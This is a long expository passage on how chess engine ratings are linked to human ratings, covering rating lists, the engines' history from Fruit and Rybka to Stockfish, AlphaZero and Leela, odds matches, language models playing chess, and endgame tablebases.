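Suppose engines A, B and C have ratings 200 points apart, based on thousands of games against one another. A then scores 13 points in 20 games against people with an average rating of 2500. A 65% score corresponds to a lead of 108 points, so A's rating on the human scale is 2608, and the 200-point gaps give the ratings of B and C.

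| Engine | Rating within the pool | Human scale, if A scores 13 | Human scale, if A scores 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2608 | 2570 |
| B | 200 | 2808 | 2770 |
| C | 400 | 3008 | 2970 |

A one-point change in A's score against people moves all three engines' ratings by 38 points. The 95% range for A's rating is about 2460 to 2810, and B and C share that uncertainty no matter how many games the engines play against each other.

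C's rating needs another assumption, because C has never played a person. Its rating of 3008 is right only if an engine that is 400 points better than A against engines is also 400 points better against people. So a list can have the wrong level, the wrong gaps between engines, or both. Moving every rating up or down by the same amount, which is called anchoring, corrects only the level.

### How the Swedish list got its level

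In July 1995 SSDF, the Swedish association, explained how it tied its computer ratings to the human scale. Its members had played several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments and used the results to set the overall level of the rating list. By the end of 1994 they had also played over 40,000 games between computers, so the link to human ratings depended on roughly one game in a hundred.

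The list's ratings were meant to match the level of Swedish ratings, which ran about 150 points below American ones. The association believed a computer that played enough Swedish opponents would end up with a rating close to its listed one. It found the list fairly consistent with results from the yearly Aegon tournament between people and computers, but added that meaningful games against people were becoming harder to arrange as programs improved.

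The margins of error on the list don't include any error in the link to human ratings. Mephisto Polgar, a dedicated chess computer, was rated 2057 ± 57 after 94 games and 1973 ± 17 after 1,693. The smaller margin shows how precisely its rating was known relative to other computers, so it would still have been 17 if the whole list had been 100 points too high.

The association also changed the level several times, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*:

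| Year | Change in level |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | about −3 |
| 1988 | about −18 |
| 1989 | about −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |

Every change lowered the ratings, by about 280 points in total. The association made the 2000 cut because the top programs were rated too high compared with people. The earlier cuts may partly reflect people learning to play against computers, as Hitech's opponents did in the same years.

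Without the cut in 2000, Rybka's rating in 2006 would have been 3002. Grace estimates that chess programs gained around 50 points a year over four decades, so if the whole scale is off by 100 points, the estimated date when machines passed the best humans is off by about two years.

### Are the gaps too wide?

Three months before the cut in 2000, Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the list had a different fault, rating the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low. Programs of the time had much the same strengths, such as short tactics and prepared openings, and the same weakness in long-range planning. A slightly improved program could therefore win many games against a similar program but fewer against a person who played differently.

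Tomic suggested replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with a number between 200 and 300 when calculating ratings from computer games. With 250, a listed gap of 400 points between two programs would shrink to 250. If Tomic was right, taking 100 points off every program made the ratings at the top more accurate and those at the bottom less accurate. Tomic gave no data, but the Belle experiments had also suggested that games between similar programs exaggerate differences in strength.

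In *Computers vs computers and humans*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) found that the strongest programs scored worse than expected against humans rated more than 100 points below them, but better than expected against players rated above 2600. An engine would then get a lower human rating from playing club players than from playing grandmasters, even if it played equally well against both.

Sonas's example was the program Shredder, which scored 8½ out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina. One field had an average rating of 2445, so Shredder's score there gives a performance rating of about 2740. The other field was 120 points weaker, so the same score gives only about 2620. But a program rated 2740 should have scored about 9.2 in the weaker event, and falling 0.7 points short over ten games could easily be luck. Sonas described the wider pattern as research in progress.

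### CCRL and the other modern lists

CCRL, a group of volunteers, has been testing engines since 2005. Its lists use only games between engines, so the overall level of its ratings is set by convention, not measured against people. The program Bayeselo calculates rating differences from the results, and the testers need a fixed point to convert those differences into four-digit ratings. Chess Engines Diary (2025), a smaller list, publishes its fixed point, setting the engine Critter 1.6a at 3230 and calculating every other rating from there.

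To keep conditions equal, CCRL's testers adjust thinking time to match an Intel i7-4770k processor, using a speed test with Stockfish 10, according to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026). A tester whose computer runs the test twice as fast gives the engines half the time. This makes games on different computers comparable, but doesn't link the ratings to human ones.

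In 2020, Larry Kaufman, who had supplied Mac Hack's opening moves in 1967, compared CCRL with CEGT, another volunteer list, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* The two lists roughly agreed at around 3500, but for engines at the level of strong amateurs, about 2100 to 2400, CCRL's ratings were some 200 to 250 points higher. Kaufman attributed this to the software, since CEGT uses a program called Ordo instead of Bayeselo. So the choice of statistical method alone can change the rating gap between a strong amateur and a top engine by 200 points or more.

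Kaufman suspected that the correct ratings lay between those of CCRL and CEGT, but results against grandmasters suggest that both lists rated older programs too low. In the same discussion, Ed Schröder pointed out that Rebel Century had drawn a four-game match in 2001 with Loek van Wely, a grandmaster rated 2714. CCRL rated the program at 2543 and CEGT at 2379. Four games are too few to prove much, and Schröder wrote Rebel, but both lists also rated Deep Fritz 10 below its performance against Kramnik, which was about 2870. CCRL rated it at 2830 and CEGT at 2659.

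The current lists disagree at the top too:

- *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), includes 162,991 games, and its leader is Lc0, an engine that uses a neural network.
- Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, gives a rating for Stockfish 18 on one processor, which was fourth on that list.
- *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)* (2026), includes a separate list for Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions.

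| List | Date | Engine | Rating | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF | May 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3610 | 40 moves in 2 hours |
| Chess Engines Diary | August 2025 | Stockfish, December 2024 version | 3760 | 3 minutes plus 3 seconds a move |
| CEGT | February 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3612 | 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move |
| CCRL, Chess960 | February 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 4103 | 40 moves in 2 minutes |

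Ratings from these lists can't be compared directly, because the lists have different opponents, time limits and starting levels. Stockfish 18 is rated 491 points higher on one list than on another, but that doesn't mean it plays Chess960 that much better than ordinary chess.

### Why the link keeps getting weaker

Regan estimates that people and computers played a few hundred notable games under standard tournament conditions over about 40 years, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. CEGT's list alone includes more than two million games between engines.

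New games against people would reveal little about how far ahead an engine is, because it would win nearly all of them. If an engine beat players rated 2800 in 20 straight games, the result would show with 95% confidence only that it was at least about 320 points stronger. To establish a rating of 3600 this way, it would have to win about 300 games in a row.

Human players and their ratings also change. Kaufman thought that a 1990 program would do worse against people today on the same hardware, because players know more about chess and have learned how to play against engines, but he admitted that this was hard to prove. In 2024, following a proposal by Sonas, FIDE raised every rating below 2000, so an engine that had earned such a rating against people before the change would need a higher one afterwards for the same play.

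An engine's rating applies to a particular computer and time limit. Faster test computers can raise the top ratings on a list, as they helped to do in Sweden in 2008. Time limits affect people and engines differently. Rebel, for example, beat Anand in fast games but lost to him in slow ones. Linking engine ratings to human ratings through five-minute games would therefore place engines higher than linking them through tournament games.

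Draws shrink the rating gaps between the strongest engines. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports 3,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and Reckless, another leading engine. Stockfish won 670, lost 256 and drew 2,074. It won more than two and a half times as many games as it lost, but it scored only 56.9%, which corresponds to a lead of 48 rating points. If only a third of the games had been drawn, with the same ratio of wins to losses, the lead would have been about 107 points.

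Draws narrow the rating gaps between engines, while similarities between the engines probably widen them. There is no way to tell how far the two effects cancel out without games against people.

### Rating the moves instead of the results

Regan's ratings from move quality avoid the need for a link between the two pools, because they use the same scale for people and machines. The method works in four steps:

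1. A strong engine, Rybka 3, evaluates essentially every legal move in each position, to a reported depth of 13 plies. Regan leaves out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions and positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each move. Regan fitted it to thousands of games by people rated from 1600 to 2700.
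3. The model allows for the fact that players make larger errors when one side already has a clear advantage.
4. Regan fits the model to the moves that a player actually made and converts the result into a rating, with a margin of two standard errors.

Suppose a position offers three moves, worth +0.5, +0.4 and −0.6 pawns. A strong player might choose them 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.08 pawns compared with always playing the best move. A weaker player who chose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time would lose 0.25 pawns on average. Given the moves chosen in many positions, one can estimate which kind of player is more likely to have made them.

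The method gets more information from each game, because a six-game match provides about 200 moves to analyse but only six results. The margins are still wide:

| Engine | Year | Regan's rating from moves | Rating from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.7 | 1978 | 2120 ± 490 | 2030 (US scale) |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 2850 ± 190 | about 2875 |
| Deep Junior | 2000 | 2845 ± 165 | about 2700 |
| Hydra | 2005 | 3160 ± 115 | 417 points above Adams |
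| Deep Fritz 10 | 2006 | 2985 ± 160 | about 2870 |
| Pocket Fritz 4 | 2009 | 2905 ± 165 | 2898 |
| Jonny | 2015 | 2970 ± 110 | no human opponents |

The two kinds of rating agree reasonably well, but Regan's method seems to favour machines. In the six matches that Kasparov and Kramnik played against machines from 1996 to 2006, it rates the machines about 260 points higher than the two champions on average. The machines scored 18½ out of 36, which corresponds to a lead of only 10 points. The gap between these two estimates is hard to explain by chance, even with such wide margins. Since the champions' official ratings were around 2800, the method rated them about 130 points too low in these matches and the machines about 130 points too high.

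Regan gives a likely reason. The method favours accuracy, but strictly speaking it measures how closely a player's choices resemble Rybka's, and another engine's choices are likely to resemble Rybka's more than a person's do.

The method also works less well for very strong engines. If a player is better than the engine judging it, the engine counts some of the player's best moves as mistakes. Regan thinks the ratings probably stop distinguishing between players somewhere below 3100. Jonny won the 2015 world computer championship, yet its rating is lower than Hydra's from ten years earlier. Regan concludes that progress flattens out over time, but above 3000 some of that flattening may come from the method. A stronger judging engine would help, though the model would still have to extrapolate from people rated no higher than 2700.

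### What a rating near 3600 means

A rating of 3600 predicts results against other engines on the same list, under the same conditions. In February 2026, CEGT rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 and the engine Caligula 5.0 at 3138. The Elo formula predicts that Stockfish would score about 94% against Caligula, and anyone with a computer can test that prediction.

There is also good evidence that today's engines are far stronger than any human, even if the lists' ratings are too high or too low overall. Deep Fritz 10 performed at about 2870 against Kramnik, which gives a starting point on the human scale. In 2020 both CCRL and CEGT rated Stockfish 11 at about 3500. Adding Stockfish's lead over Deep Fritz on these lists to 2870 gives it a rating on the human scale. Halving the lead first allows for the most severe correction that Tomic suggested.

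| | CCRL | CEGT |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11's lead over Deep Fritz 10 | 670 | 841 |
| Human rating, using the full lead | 3540 | 3711 |
| Human rating, using half the lead | 3205 | 3290 |

The starting figure of 2870 is uncertain by about 100 points. Even if it is 100 points too high and every gap on the lists is twice its true size, Stockfish 11 would be rated above 3100, over 200 points higher than Carlsen's peak of 2882, and newer versions are stronger.

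The evidence doesn't narrow the rating any further. It also doesn't show how close engines are to perfect play, which may limit how high ratings can go. A player at Carlsen's peak rating should score about 14 points in 100 games against an engine whose true rating on the human scale is 3200, but fewer than two against one rated 3600.

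## Engines after the human contests, 2005 to 2026

Engines gained several hundred rating points between Deep Fritz 10 in 2006 and Stockfish 11 in 2020, however one interprets the rating lists. They played hardly any games against strong human players in that period. Programmers shared their code, found a better way to test small changes, and after 2017 learned to replace the hand-written evaluation function with a neural network.

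### Fruit and Rybka

In 2005 the French programmer Fabien Letouzey published the source code of Fruit, an engine that finished second in that year's world computer championship. Anyone could now read how a top engine worked. Fruit's evaluation function was fairly simple, but it scored each position twice, once with weights for the middlegame and once with weights for the endgame, and blended the two scores according to how many pieces remained. If a king in the centre lowers the score by 0.5 pawns in the middlegame and raises it by 0.3 in the endgame, halfway between the two it lowers the score by 0.1. The score therefore changes gradually instead of jumping after a single exchange of pieces.

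Rybka appeared in December 2005. Its programmer, the international master Vasik Rajlich, had studied Fruit closely. A year later Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list, more than 90 points above the previous leader, Shredder 9. Both ratings were on the same 1.2 GHz processor, so the gain came from software. Rybka won four world computer championships in a row, but in 2011 the organisers concluded that Rajlich had copied code from Fruit and Crafty, which he denied, and they took the titles away.

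### Late move reductions

Fruit also helped to popularise late move reductions, which nearly all strong engines now use. If a program tries its most promising moves first, the fifteenth move on its list is seldom the best. The program therefore spends less time on it:

1. It searches the first few moves to the full depth.
2. It searches the later ones less deeply, perhaps by two plies, and checks only whether any of them beats the best score so far.
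3. If one does, the program searches that move again to the full depth.

Suppose a position has 35 moves, none of which produces a cutoff, and a full-depth search of each takes one unit of work, or 35 units in total. If each ply multiplies the work by six, a search two plies shallower takes 1/36 of a unit, so searching four moves at full depth and the other 31 at the reduced depth takes about 4.9 units. If three of the reduced moves then need a second search at full depth, the total rises to about 7.9. The program makes this saving at many positions along the same line, so the savings multiply.

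Bernstein's program of the 1950s discarded unpromising moves altogether. A program that only searches them less deeply looks at them again each time it deepens its overall search. A move searched to ten plies during a 12-ply search is searched to 12 during a 14-ply search, so a program that misjudges a good move usually finds it later instead of missing it. According to comments in Stockfish's code, the method was worth about 200 rating points in 2020 and nearer 100 in some later versions, perhaps because other kinds of pruning had made it partly redundant.

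### Stockfish's public tests

Stockfish began in 2008, when Marco Costalba took over the code of Glaurung, an open-source engine by Tord Romstad. Its developers soon had trouble measuring improvements, because most useful changes to a strong engine add only a rating point or two. An engine that is two points stronger scores 50.29% against the original. If half the games are draws, it takes about 60,000 games for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

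In 2013 Gary Linscott set up Fishtest, a website that tests changes to Stockfish by spreading games across volunteers' computers. A developer submits a changed version, which plays the current one with about ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. Fishtest keeps checking whether the results fit a small gain better than no gain, and it stops the test when the evidence is strong enough either way, so a bad change may fail after a few thousand games. A change that passes normally has to pass again in games about six times as long before the maintainers accept it.

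The changes can be very small. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926* (2020) lists one from August 2020 that adjusted Stockfish's choice between two evaluation functions according to the number of pawns on the board, and the developer's note links to the test it passed. Stockfish gained about 120 points in the first year of Fishtest. The Stockfish team estimated that version 14, from 2021, was at least 400 points ahead of version 7, a top engine in 2016, or about 80 a year. These figures come mostly from games Stockfish played against itself, which tend to exaggerate gains.

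### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaZero, which had started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing itself. Its neural network takes in a position and returns an expected result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), along with a probability for each legal move, which estimates how likely a search is to choose that move.

AlphaZero doesn't use alpha-beta. It grows its tree one position at a time, and at each position on the way down it follows the move with the highest value of

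Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together and c is a constant. With c = 1.5 and N = 100, three moves might look like this:

| Move | P | Tries so far | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 79 | +0.10 | 0.19 |
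| B | 0.30 | 19 | +0.05 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.15 |

The search tries B next because it has explored B much less than A, even though A has done better so far. If B keeps scoring poorly, its total falls and the search goes back to A. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most.

In training, AlphaZero played against itself, searching 800 positions for each move. The network then learned to predict the share of tries each move had received and the final result of the game. In the example, its probability for A would rise from 0.50 towards 0.79. The search improves on the network's first guess, so learning from the search improves the network, which makes the next search better.

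DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish four hours into a nine-hour training run. But the run used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate 44 million games, which would have taken a single chip about five years.

### The matches with Stockfish

AlphaZero played two main matches against Stockfish 8:

| | Published December 2017 | Published December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
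| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processor threads | 64 | 44 |
| Stockfish's transposition table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Rating lead | 100 | 52 |

Romstad objected that Stockfish 8 was a year old in the first match, that its hash table was far too small, and that the fixed minute a move made no use of the work its developers had put into deciding when it should spend more time on a move. The complaint about the table was a good one, because Stockfish examined about 4.2 billion positions a move, at 70 million a second, and a 1 GB table has room for about 100 million.

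The second match addressed the objections to the time control and the hash table, and AlphaZero's lead was about half as large as in the first. DeepMind also reported wins against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. The objection to the hardware is harder to settle. AlphaZero ran on four AI chips that could do far more arithmetic than Stockfish's processors, though Stockfish could not have used such chips. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, which needed ten times as much thinking time to keep up.

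### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so volunteers led at first by Linscott rebuilt it in 2018 as an open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero. People generated its training games on their own graphics cards. In very fast games against an early version running on one consumer card, the American grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*. That score corresponds to a rating lead of 400 points for Leela, though engines do better against humans in very fast games than in slower ones.

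In 2019 Leela became the first neural-network engine to win the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online event on powerful computers, beating Stockfish 53½–46½. It won again in 2020 by 52½–47½, but Stockfish won the finals before and after those. In their four finals against each other up to July 2020, Leela won 56 games and Stockfish 52. The two engines were about equally strong, though they had reached that strength by very different methods.

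### A small network on an ordinary processor

Stockfish then adopted its own neural network, NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network). Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, introduced the idea. The network replaces only the evaluation function, and Stockfish still searches with alpha-beta. The network therefore has to score tens of millions of positions a second without a graphics card.

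The first version had about 41,000 inputs for each side. Each input stood for that side's king on one square and another piece on a second square, and at most 30 could be on at once. The first layer, which was far larger than the later ones, added up the weights of the active inputs in 256 sums, so calculating them from scratch took up to 7,680 additions. An ordinary move changed only two inputs, one for the square the piece left and one for the square it reached. The engine subtracted one set of weights and added the other, which took 512 operations. It had to recalculate all the sums for a side only when that side's king moved.

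With the network, Stockfish still searched only about half as many positions per second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Halving the speed reduces search depth by about 0.4 of a ply, and the better evaluation more than made up for it. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* put the gain over version 11 at about 130 Elo points. In the next three TCEC finals against Leela, Stockfish won 51 games and lost 24.

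At first Stockfish kept its old evaluation function for positions where one side was well ahead in material. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a saved page of the Chessprogramming wiki, this made it up to 10% faster and added 20 points. By August 2023 the old function was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to *SF wiki exploration*, a forum copy of the project's wiki, and the developers deleted it. They had also stopped relying on Stockfish's own evaluations for training. Stockfish 18's network learned from more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, so AlphaZero's method now contributes to Stockfish's strength, although Stockfish does not use AlphaZero's search.

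### The leading engines in late 2026

The Stockfish team released version 18 on 31 January 2026 and version 19 later in the year. In the project's own tests, version 17 gained up to 46 points over version 16, version 18 up to 46 over version 17, and version 19 up to 44 over version 18. That adds up to at most 136 points in about three years, or 45 a year, a little over half the rate between 2016 and 2021. In terms of speed, version 17 could analyse a game about as well as version 14 in no more than a sixth of the time.

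TCEC's 29th season ended in April 2026. In the final, Stockfish beat Reckless, a newcomer that had qualified ahead of Leela, by 59–41 and won its 12th title in a row (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). That score corresponds to a lead of 63 Elo points. Only 36 of the 100 games were draws, compared with 81 in Stockfish's 2019 final against AllieStein, largely because the organisers now choose openings that give one side an advantage.

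In May, CCRL (2026) calculated a blitz rating list from nearly two million games. Stockfish 17.1 led the list with a rating of 3792 on eight processors. Another tester, Pohl (2026), fixes the same version's rating at 3854 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because its link to human ratings is weak.

Leela is advancing more slowly. Version 0.32 came out in 2025, and in April 2026 the team hoped to release another soon. According to the team's report, which Jung (2026) reposted in *Lc0 Status Update*, several attempts to improve a leading network through more self-play had only brought it back to its earlier strength. A failed storage server had also interrupted training since January.

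### Matches at odds

Strong players can still compete with engines that give odds, meaning that the engine starts with fewer pieces. In 2007 Rybka gave the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn in every game and won 5½–2½. A year later Vadim Milov, rated about 2700, beat Rybka 4½–3½ in a match that mixed several small handicaps. A later engine, Komodo Dragon, gave grandmasters a knight in three matches and won three games, drew eight and lost ten, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

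Engines play badly when giving odds if they assume a perfect opponent, because they then evaluate every move as losing and barely favor complicated moves over simple ones. Leela's developers first added a setting called contempt, which makes it expect mistakes from its opponent. Leela used this setting against David Navara at knight odds in March 2024. Volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, which made Leela much stronger still, as a participant recalled in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

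| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang | knight | 10 minutes plus 5 seconds at first, later 3 plus 2 | 9½–4½ |
| Hikaru Nakamura | knight | blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | 9½–4½ |
| grandmasters in the top 50 | rook | mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | 44½–14½ |
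| players averaging 2166 | rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong | queen for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second | 14–20 |

The time control matters a great deal in these games. Judging by the scores in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Liang lost six and drew four of the ten games at the fastest speed, but won one and drew three of the four slower games. According to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura had White in eight of his 14 games at rook odds and expected the extra material to help more than it did. In the challenge that Xiong won, Leela gave up its queen for a knight and still beat all the other grandmasters and international masters (Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026)).

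The best evidence at a slow time control comes from Jerusalem in November 2025, where 17 players played 31 games in person at rook odds against Leela Chess Zero, with little chance to cheat. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in the blitz games with top grandmasters. Both figures could be inaccurate. Twelve of the 17 players were aged 12 to 23 and probably stronger than their ratings, while Leela was moving at blitz speed in up to 12 games at once. By the report's estimate, an international master rated about 2400 would score 50% against Leela in slow games with an extra rook, and a grandmaster rated about 2600 would do so with an extra knight.

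These estimates show how large a head start people need, but they don't give Leela a rating on the human scale. The knight is worth 600 points to the grandmaster if Leela's rating without a handicap is 3200, and 1,000 points if it is 3600. Nobody has separately measured the value of a knight at that level.

### Language models at chess

General-purpose language models, which learn mainly from text, are still far weaker at chess than engines but have improved quickly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the models tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average chess.com user, who is rated 611 there. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had newer models play 32 games each against engines of various strengths and estimated their ratings on the Lichess website's scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, while the median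 grandmaster is rated 2730. The exact size of the improvement is unclear because the two websites use different scales and 32 games leave a wide margin of error. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, where language models play one another at chess and nine other games. Game Arena's ratings come only from games between the models, so they can't be compared with human ratings.

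## Endgame tables and perfect play, 1970 to 2026

An engine's score for a position is an estimate, but for positions with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings, programmers have computed the exact result and stored it in tablebases. The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed such tables in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein analysed several three- and four-piece endings in his 1970 doctoral thesis.

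### Working backwards from checkmate

The method is called retrograde analysis. Take the ending in which White has a king and queen and Black has only a king:

1. The program lists every arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Because the board can be turned and reflected, Black's king needs only ten different squares. That leaves at most 60 squares for White's king and 62 for the queen, or about 37,200 arrangements.
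2. It finds every checkmate and labels it "lost in 0" for Black.
3. It looks at the positions with White to move. If at least one move leads to a position that Black has lost, White has won, and the distance is one ply longer.
4. It looks at the positions with Black to move. If every legal move leads to a position that White has won, Black has lost.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a round adds no new labels. Every position still without a label is a draw.

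Here is one short chain, with White's queen on g7 until the last move:

| To move | White king | White queen | Black king | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | c6 | b7 | b8 | lost in 0 | checkmate |
| Black | c6 | d7 | d8 | lost in 0 | checkmate |
| White | c6 | g7 | b8 | won in 1 ply | queen to b7 |
| White | c6 | g7 | d8 | won in 1 ply | queen to d7 |
| Black | c6 | g7 | c8 | lost in 2 plies | the king can go only to b8 or d8 |
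| White | c5 | g7 | c8 | won in 3 plies | king to c6 |

The longest forced checkmate in this ending takes ten moves. The positions White can't win are draws because Black is stalemated or can take the queen.

This is minimax run in reverse, and it needs no evaluation function. *Play Chess with God* (Cox, 2008) credits Ken Thompson, Belle's co-designer, with making it practical by recognizing that a few pieces can produce an enormous number of move sequences but relatively few positions. If White has about 25 moves at each turn and Black about four, ten moves by each side produce about 10^20 lines, but the table has fewer than 75,000 entries.

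Before a program can build the table for an ending, it needs the tables for the endings that can follow from it. A capture leaves one piece fewer, and a pawn that reaches the last rank becomes another piece.

### Three ways to count the distance

A table can store the distance to mate, to conversion (a winning capture, a promotion or mate) or to the next winning capture or pawn move. The move ranked best can depend on which distance the table stores. In one position with a queen against a rook, White can take the rook at once and mate on the third move, or ignore the rook and mate on the second. A table of distances to conversion ranks the capture first, although it delays mate by a move.

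Some positions that an endgame table lists as wins are draws in a real game because of the fifty-move rule, which lets either player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. With two bishops against a knight, for example, White may need 66 moves to win the knight. FIDE allowed 75 moves for six endings of this kind in 1988 but went back to fifty in 1992.

Under the fifty-move rule, playing for the quickest mate can also turn a win into a draw. Suppose the quickest mate requires 60 moves before the first capture, while a slower route captures on move 45. A player who takes the quicker route allows a draw. The Syzygy tables, the most widely used set, therefore count the moves to the next capture or pawn move. According to revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the resulting play can look unintuitive but always secures the right result under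 the rule.

### Walter Browne and the queen against the rook

Players had known since the 18th century that a queen beats a rook, and they thought the win was fairly easy. They also assumed that the rook had to stay close to its king, or the queen would attack both with one move and take the rook on the next. Thompson's table for Belle showed that the rook could often leave its king safely and hold out for up to 31 moves, as Regan explains.

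One defensive trick is to put the rook on the same diagonal as White's king. The queen usually has to attack the rook diagonally, because the rook could capture it along a row or file, and the king blocks one of those diagonals.

In 1978 Thompson challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a queen against Belle's rook. The starting position was a win in 31 moves, which left Browne 19 moves to spare under the fifty-move rule. After 45 moves he saw that he could not win the rook in time and conceded a draw. He studied the ending and tried again later that month from a different position. This time he captured the rook on move 50, the last move allowed. DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, describes the final 16 moves as repeated zugzwang, in which every move available to Belle made its position worse.

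Other strong players did no better at first. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes a tournament in New Jersey where top players called the ending quite easy and then repeatedly failed at it.

### From four pieces to eight

Thompson later computed all the five-piece endings and the six-piece endings without pawns. Lewis Stiller had already published some six-piece results in 1991, and Haworth and Heinz (2001), in *ken*, report that Thompson's tables confirmed them all. Researchers at Moscow State University finished nearly all the seven-piece endings on the Lomonosov supercomputer in 2012. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first full set in 2018, after five months of computing.

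| Pieces | Positions | Size in Syzygy format | Longest known win, in moves to conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB | 33 |
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 GB | 115 |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB | 243 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB | 517 |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 1.5 to 2 PB (estimate) | 584 |

Better compression made the larger sets usable. The Lomonosov tables took up 140 TB, while the Syzygy set stores each seven-piece position in about a third of a bit on average.

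The records are longer when counted to mate, at 262 moves with six pieces and 549 with seven. Regan gives an earlier seven-piece record of 545. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who has computed many of these endings, objects to counting this way. In ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), he points out that the 549-move win begins with six moves that promote a pawn to a knight, and that the real difficulty starts only then. Counting to conversion leaves out such preliminary moves.

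The longest known forced win had more than doubled in length with each added piece, so people expected one of over 1,000 moves with eight pieces. Bourzutschky searched the eight-piece endings without pawns, and the longest win he found took 584 moves. Eight-piece endings with pawns could still contain a longer one.

A full eight-piece set remains years away. In May 2026 de Man, posting as syzygy, released a program that can in principle build it on ordinary computers with enough disk space (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). He had finished two of the 2,520 tables, both for endings that practically never occur. One, four knights against two rooks, took under six hours. He estimated about 12 days for each of the largest tables without pawns and a month for the largest with one pawn, and did not expect a full set before the end of 2030. He thought the main obstacle would be finding someone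 to host two petabytes of data.

Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of eight-piece tables by Bourzutschky, which he and Niklas Fiekas put online in 2025. The set covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, and any capture leads to the finished seven-piece tables, so most of the other eight-piece tables aren't needed for the computation. These positions are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games. The tables confirm that in a famous 1984 game between Karpov and Kasparov, only one bishop move, into the corner, would have drawn. Analysts had needed about thirty years to establish that convincingly.

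### Can people understand perfect play?

The Dutch player and writer Tim Krabbé replayed the 262-move win, in which a rook and knight beat two knights. In a passage Cox reprints, he wrote that "every move is the truth" but that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner. Regan writes that many of the six-piece wins are thought to be too hard for humans to carry out.

Experts have learned a good deal from the shorter wins in endgame tables. The grandmaster John Nunn studied the queen-against-rook table and divided the win into stages. White drives the rook back from a defence on the fourth row to one on the third, then to the second, and finally reaches a position that the French player Philidor published in 1777, in which Black must give up the rook or be mated. Nunn thought a strong player could work out the last part during a game, but breaking the third-row defence takes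 a surprising queen retreat that players have to know beforehand. The ending is still hard to play. In 2006 the leading grandmaster Alexander Morozevich spent about 40 moves trying to win it and then allowed a draw by stalemate.

The tables have also corrected textbooks. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed a defensive setup that they believed would let a knight draw against two bishops, but the tables show that the bishops generally win. *A Prophecy Fulfilled*, in the endgame magazine EG, cited Thompson's work as evidence that a computer can change endgame theory.

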